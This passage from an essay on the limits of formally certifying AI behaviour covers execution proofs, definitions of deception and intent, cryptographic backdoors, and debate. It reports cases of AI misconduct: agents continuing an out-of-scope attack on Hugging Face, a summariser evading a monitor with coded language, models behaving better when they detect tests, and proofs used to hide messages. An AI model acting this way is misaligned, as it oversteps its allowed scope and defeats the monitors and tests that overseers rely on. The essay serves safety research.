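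Other estimates are even less favourable. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per word fragment for Llama-2-7B with a general-purpose system. For zkLLM on the 13-billion-parameter version, it gives 986 seconds to compute a commitment and 803 seconds for the proof. It also cites an extrapolation that an answer of 2,000 fragments would take 23 days for commitments and another 18 for proofs. That is probably too pessimistic, because a provider needs to commit to fixed weights only once, and a transformer can process a finished text in a single pass, so one proof might cover many fragments. But even a large saving would leave these proofs far too slow for a chatbot. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by proving each layer separately.

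The lightweight protocol is much faster because it doesn't prove the whole computation. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the network, then reveals only the values and weights along one path through it, so the check can miss cheating elsewhere. If a provider faked 1 per cent of the neurons and a checker looked at 100 chosen at random, the checker would find a faked one about 63 per cent of the time. Repeated checks would soon catch a provider who cheats regularly, which may be enough for a commercial contract, but a single instance of cheating could well go undetected.

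Some methods need less computation and don't use cryptographic proofs. *DiFR* sorts them into those that compare a model's internal values and those that examine the words it produced. Both kinds have to allow for the same model giving slightly different results on different chips, which can happen because of the rounding described above.

An execution proof shows where an answer came from, but not that the answer is true or harmless. It can still make other certificates more useful. A proof that a small network keeps an aircraft's outputs within safe limits concerns a particular set of weights, and an execution proof can show a remote user that those weights are the ones in use. For programs on a company's servers, that would answer part of Dickson's objection that people can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them.

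Proofs can also cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. Such a proof would let a developer show that a model's weights came from a particular procedure applied to particular data, without publishing the data or the weights. A regulator could use it, for example, to confirm that the developer left out a forbidden dataset. But training involves running the model on vast amounts of text and adjusting the weights after each batch, so it takes far more computation than a single answer. Proofs of single answers already take too much computation for the largest models, so a proof of their entire training seems far off. It also wouldn't show what the model had learned from the data, since developers are often surprised by the result even when they follow their procedure exactly.

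## Why claims about a model's intent resist certification

People who rely on an AI model often want assurance that it isn't trying to deceive them, which output bounds and proofs of execution don't provide. Certifying this the way a kernel certifies a theorem would require a formal definition of "trying to deceive", a formal description of the model and the people it talks to, and evidence a small program could check. Researchers have made progress on the definition, but even the best definitions apply to a simplified diagram of a situation, and nobody can yet certify that such a diagram fits a large network.

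### Defining deception

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition, under which a system deceives if its signals systematically cause false beliefs in a receiver, who then acts in the system's favour. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) also focuses on observable behaviour that could mislead. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology and requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

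These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps telling customers that only two items are left, because sentences like that led to sales during its training. Under the survey's definition, the chatbot deceives customers who believe it and buy. Under the psychological definition, whether it deceives them also depends on whether it has any belief about the stock.

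*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows why one might require intent before calling a program deceptive. Its example is a program that flips two coins to decide whether it claims to trade on insider information and whether it claims to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output describes a crime and a cover-up, although the program has no trade to conceal and no intent to deceive.

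Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish three cases. A stick insect's body misleads predators. A dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Only the poker player's deception is strategic, and strategic deception is the kind that could let an AI system defeat safety tests. One can test whether a dog is whining from habit or bluffing by making its owner visibly sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its tactics.

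Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack examples of AI behaviour they can confidently label strategic deception, so they can't measure how reliable a deception detector is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, and concludes that the methods so far don't support strong claims either way. That should concern people who want to certify a model as honest as much as people who accuse it of scheming.

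### Intention as a reason for acting

The most precise definitions of intention depend on what would take away an agent's reason to act. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

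*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention mathematically. The definition requires a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and how each depends on the others, along with the agent's probabilities for the possible situations and a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Ward and colleagues later corrected a flaw in this definition. It could count an app whose utility function rewards video watching as intending that a user fall asleep with the app running, even though the app can't influence whether the user falls asleep.

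*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception based on intention. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. In the paper's example, a war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, but can't see the defender's type, only whether it stands its ground or retreats. The defender scores 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender is to retreat.

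If the defender always stands its ground, the attacker does best to attack only after a retreat. A weak defender then faces these scores:

| Weak defender's choice | Attacker's response | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stand its ground | Holds back | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Retreat | Attacks | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Retreat, if the attacker were certain to hold back | Holds back | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The last row shows the defender's intention. If the attacker were certain to hold back, the weak defender would rather retreat, so it stands its ground only to influence the attacker. The attacker wrongly believes that the defender is strong, and the defender doesn't share that belief, so all three conditions for deception hold.

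This game has only two possible situations, so a program can check for deception by going through both. Sahbane and colleagues wrote such a program and describe it as sound and complete. So in a small, fully specified game, "this agent does not deceive" is a formal statement that a checker could confirm.

### Whether the diagram fits the network

Two reasonable diagrams of the same event can give opposite answers about what someone intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the diagram has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person intends the hit but not the death, because only the hit stops the trolley. If the diagram has one variable for both, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner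 call intention "very much model dependent".

Unlike a war game, a language model doesn't come with defined variables and scores, and nobody knows which utility function, if any, describes it. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version of their definition of intent that relies only on behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. In one test, a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get help to the user, which seems right.

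The same method can also misidentify intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped when that outcome was guaranteed. More likely, the added sentence triggered the refusal by making the danger obvious.

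Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and goals, provided the agent chooses the best possible policy under every change to its environment and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4 comes close to meeting these conditions. But a certificate would have to prove that the network meets them exactly, or at least that it reacts to every relevant change as the diagram predicts. The compact proofs for small transformers suggest how hard that would be, since they covered networks with about 8,300 weights and a task that was easy to define.

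### Four obstacles

The lack of an agreed definition may be the easiest of the four obstacles to reduce. People can agree on narrow conventions, for example that a coding model must never report a test as passed when the log shows that it failed. Measures of deception can also improve. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes one that matches human judgements better than four earlier measures. That helps developers train models, but it doesn't provide a definition that settles every case.

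The open-ended world is harder to deal with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This help may be harmless today but could become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar binding. Deception involves other people's beliefs, so a formal description of it would have to include everyone the model might talk to. One can shrink the world, as the war game does, but then the certificate covers only the smaller world.

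Proof length would remain a problem even with a perfect definition and a closed world, because a language model can receive far too many inputs to check one by one. Better interpretability, or networks designed to be easy to analyse, might allow proofs that cover enormous groups of inputs at once. Nobody has shown that this is impossible for large models, but the errors that build up from layer to layer are a reason for doubt.

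Cryptography supplies the fourth obstacle, hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key control a model's output by changing its input slightly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company could later sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about such backdoors:

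- For any classifier, there is a backdoored version that an efficient tester can't tell apart by trying inputs. Without the key, the tester can't find even one input on which the two differ.
- For certain training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, an efficient tester can't detect the backdoor even with all the weights and training data.

Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions that most specialists believe.

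The second result also implies that, even if every clean network from one of these training methods resisted small changes to its inputs, no fast program could find valid certificates of this for most of them. Backdoored networks don't resist such changes, so a sound checker would reject every certificate for them. Such a program would therefore separate clean networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

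But the theorem assumes that somebody plants the backdoor on purpose, and doesn't show that ordinary training hides behaviour this way. The result for testers who can see the weights also doesn't cover today's language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted only by tampering with the training data would be detectable.

Some defenses don't require detecting a backdoor. A customer could require proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, and supply the random numbers itself, since the company needs control over them to plant the second kind of backdoor. This works if the company contributes only computing power, but is much harder to arrange if it also contributes expertise. The customer could also add random noise to every input, which can disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor, provided the customer knows roughly how large those changes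 are. Goldwasser and other colleagues published another paper in 2025, on removing backdoors without detecting them.

### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Many writers put Rice's theorem (1953) ahead of these four obstacles. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from this and from Gödel's theorem that any verifier will either fail to certify some safe systems or issue false certificates.

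A verifier that misses some safe systems can still be very useful. Rice's theorem rules out a method that judges arbitrary programs, but a certificate only has to work for the program that somebody wants to use. The theorem also applies to sorting lists correctly, yet people have proved many particular sorting programs correct. Similarly, Lean's kernel can't confirm every true statement, but mathematicians still use it.

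*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the limit with two programs. The first looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Whether the safe stays shut depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved. The second searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. No sound checker can certify this program, so it never opens the safe and is in fact safe. A gatekeeper can refuse both programs, since few customers need them.

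Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody builds them deliberately. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". He recommends that a gatekeeper use a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes those it must refuse, without trying to judge the rest.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited running time. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that an ordinary feed-forward network always finishes, so one could in principle test every input, though in practice this would take far too much computation. Putting a model in a loop, as in an AI agent, can bring undecidability back, and limiting the number of steps removes it again. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from parts with proven properties, or adding a filter that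 replaces any output a formal test rejects.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's input-output behaviour. If two programs can behave identically while only one means to deceive, then intent is not such a property and the theorem does not apply to it. This does not make certification easier, because the certifier then has no behavioural statement to check.

### Why one violation counts for more than many good results

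A claim that a model never does something is much easier to refute than to prove. For the rule "never open the safe", a certificate of violation can be just the number of the step at which the program opens the safe, and a checker can confirm it by running the program to that step. But a program that has not opened the safe in a million steps may still open it on the next one.

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Großmann, an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that agents recognised the attack as unintended and carried on. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that the group should continue. This record refutes any claim that these agents always stop at the limits of their task.

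A log of a model's behaviour is not enough to refute a claim about its intent. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries prove that the model was biased, but it may have been concealing the bias deliberately, or it may only have picked up a habit. One good example therefore refutes the claim that the model never writes biased summaries, but may not refute the claim that it isn't trying to deceive us.

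Good behaviour in tests provides only statistical evidence for a claim about a model's intent. If a model behaves honestly in 10,000 independent tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that it behaves dishonestly in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000, as long as the tests resemble real use. With a million conversations a day, that would still allow up to about 300 deceptive ones daily.

Even this modest conclusion fails if the model can recognise a test. If every test has signs that it is a test, a model that is always honest and one that is honest only when it notices those signs will produce the same results, however many tests are run. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this and demonstrates it with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. After extra training, the model complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation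 and behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs, such as the model's internal workings.

### What developers offer instead

Developers publish system cards, which are reports that accompany new models and now often include tests for deception. Some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, judges that there is a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would undermine people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It combines test results with arguments about what the model could do unnoticed. Outsiders can examine and dispute such an argument, but no program can check it. Even if somebody formalised its logic, a checker would confirm only that the conclusion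 follows from premises such as "the model behaves in use as it did in tests".

That premise is doubtful, because models often recognise tests:

- In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people.
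- Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this awareness, some misbehaviour became more frequent.
- Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. That suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is.

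Suppressing the signals inside the network that the model uses to recognise a test provides some of the internal evidence that Santos-Grueiro asks for. But this method is still a test, and the researchers could have missed other such signals.

### When the producer's motives don't matter

The strongest argument for small checkers is that nobody needs to know what a model intends if a program checks what it produces. Within its limits, this argument is correct. If Claude had wanted to mislead mathematicians about the Riemann hypothesis, it would still have needed a formal proof that passed every checker. Guaranteed Safe AI, which puts an untrusted system behind a verifier, is based on the same reasoning.

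A checker rules out only false statements, and a dishonest generator can do harm with true ones. Suppose a company asks an AI model for two secret primes for an encryption key, which is secure only if outsiders can't factor their product. The model returns 83 and 97, with valid Pratt certificates proving that both are prime. But the primes are so close together that their product, 8051, is easy to factor. The next square above 8051 is 90² = 8100, and the difference is 49, or 7². So 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. The same method works on enormous primes that are close enough together.

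The company can require the primes to be far apart, and a checker can enforce that condition. But no property of the numbers shows that the model picked them at random, or that it hasn't passed them to someone else. The company can fix this by having a small trusted program choose the primes, so that the model can't influence the choice.

If a specification mentions only the output, a program can sort every list correctly, satisfy the specification, and still send a copy of each list to a stranger. The specification should therefore limit everything the program may do, as the safety policies in proof-carrying code limit a program's access to memory.

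A certificate can also carry a message. If a proof contains 20 places where either of two steps would be valid, the generator can use those choices to encode 20 bits without making the proof invalid. Großmann cites work showing that AI agents can hide their coordination in ordinary messages. The recipient could pass on only the checker's verdict and keep the certificate away from other AI systems.

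### Interactive proofs and debate

A certificate is a single message, but a checker can sometimes learn more by asking questions. Suppose two graphs have the same number of nodes. If they are the same apart from the names of the nodes, a list that matches the names is a short certificate. If they are different, nobody knows a short certificate that works in every case. In an interactive proof, the checker secretly picks one of the graphs, scrambles its node names and asks the prover which graph it picked. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million, whatever the prover's motives.

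Debate applies a similar idea to questions that a person or another model has to judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Suppose one claims a total for a ledger with 1,024 entries. The judge asks it for the totals of the two halves, which must add up to the claimed total. If the claim is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. After ten rounds of this, and ten additions by the judge, only one entry is left, and the judge looks it up.

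In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can settle. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Interactive proofs reach the same class, but their checker follows fixed rules, while a human judge of a debate can be tired or gullible.

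Experiments with debate have been encouraging but limited. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people judge questions about stories they hadn't read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they could check some of the disputed facts.

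Debate may fail when an argument has no step that the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can sometimes break a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't find the flaw. A dispute about intent might depend on whether the model believed a sentence when it wrote it, and the judge has no record of that to check. The debaters might also cooperate, especially if they are copies of the model in question.

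Debate can still help with a weakness of proof checkers. A checker accepts the primality certificates for 83 and 97 and checks nothing else, but an opponent rewarded for finding faults has a reason to point out that the primes are too close together.

### Which safety claims a checker can support

This table applies the same test to eight claims about AI systems. "Certifiable" assumes a sound checker and working hardware, as for any theorem.

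| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This program, written by an AI model, never reads memory it shouldn't. | Certifiable | The rule is formal, and the proof can come with the program. |
| This small network's output stays within these limits for every input in this region. | Certifiable | The claim is exact, if the proof covers the rounded arithmetic of the real computer. Large models are out of reach. |
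| These weights produced this answer. | Certifiable under assumptions | The proof relies on cryptography, and is too slow for the largest models. |
| This agent broke its rules on this occasion. | Certifiable under assumptions | One record is enough if the log is authentic and the rule is formal. |
| This agent can't send data out except through this gate. | Certifiable under assumptions | The gate can be simple, verified code, but the agent must have no other channel. |
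| This network has no backdoor. | Not from the finished network in general | For some training methods, no efficient test can tell. Verified training with the customer's random numbers could support the claim. |
| This chatbot will never help anyone make a biological weapon. | Not certifiable | Nobody has a formal description of every kind of help or of the biology. |
| This model isn't trying to deceive us. | Not certifiable | Researchers have no agreed definition, and nobody can prove that a causal model of intention fits the network. |
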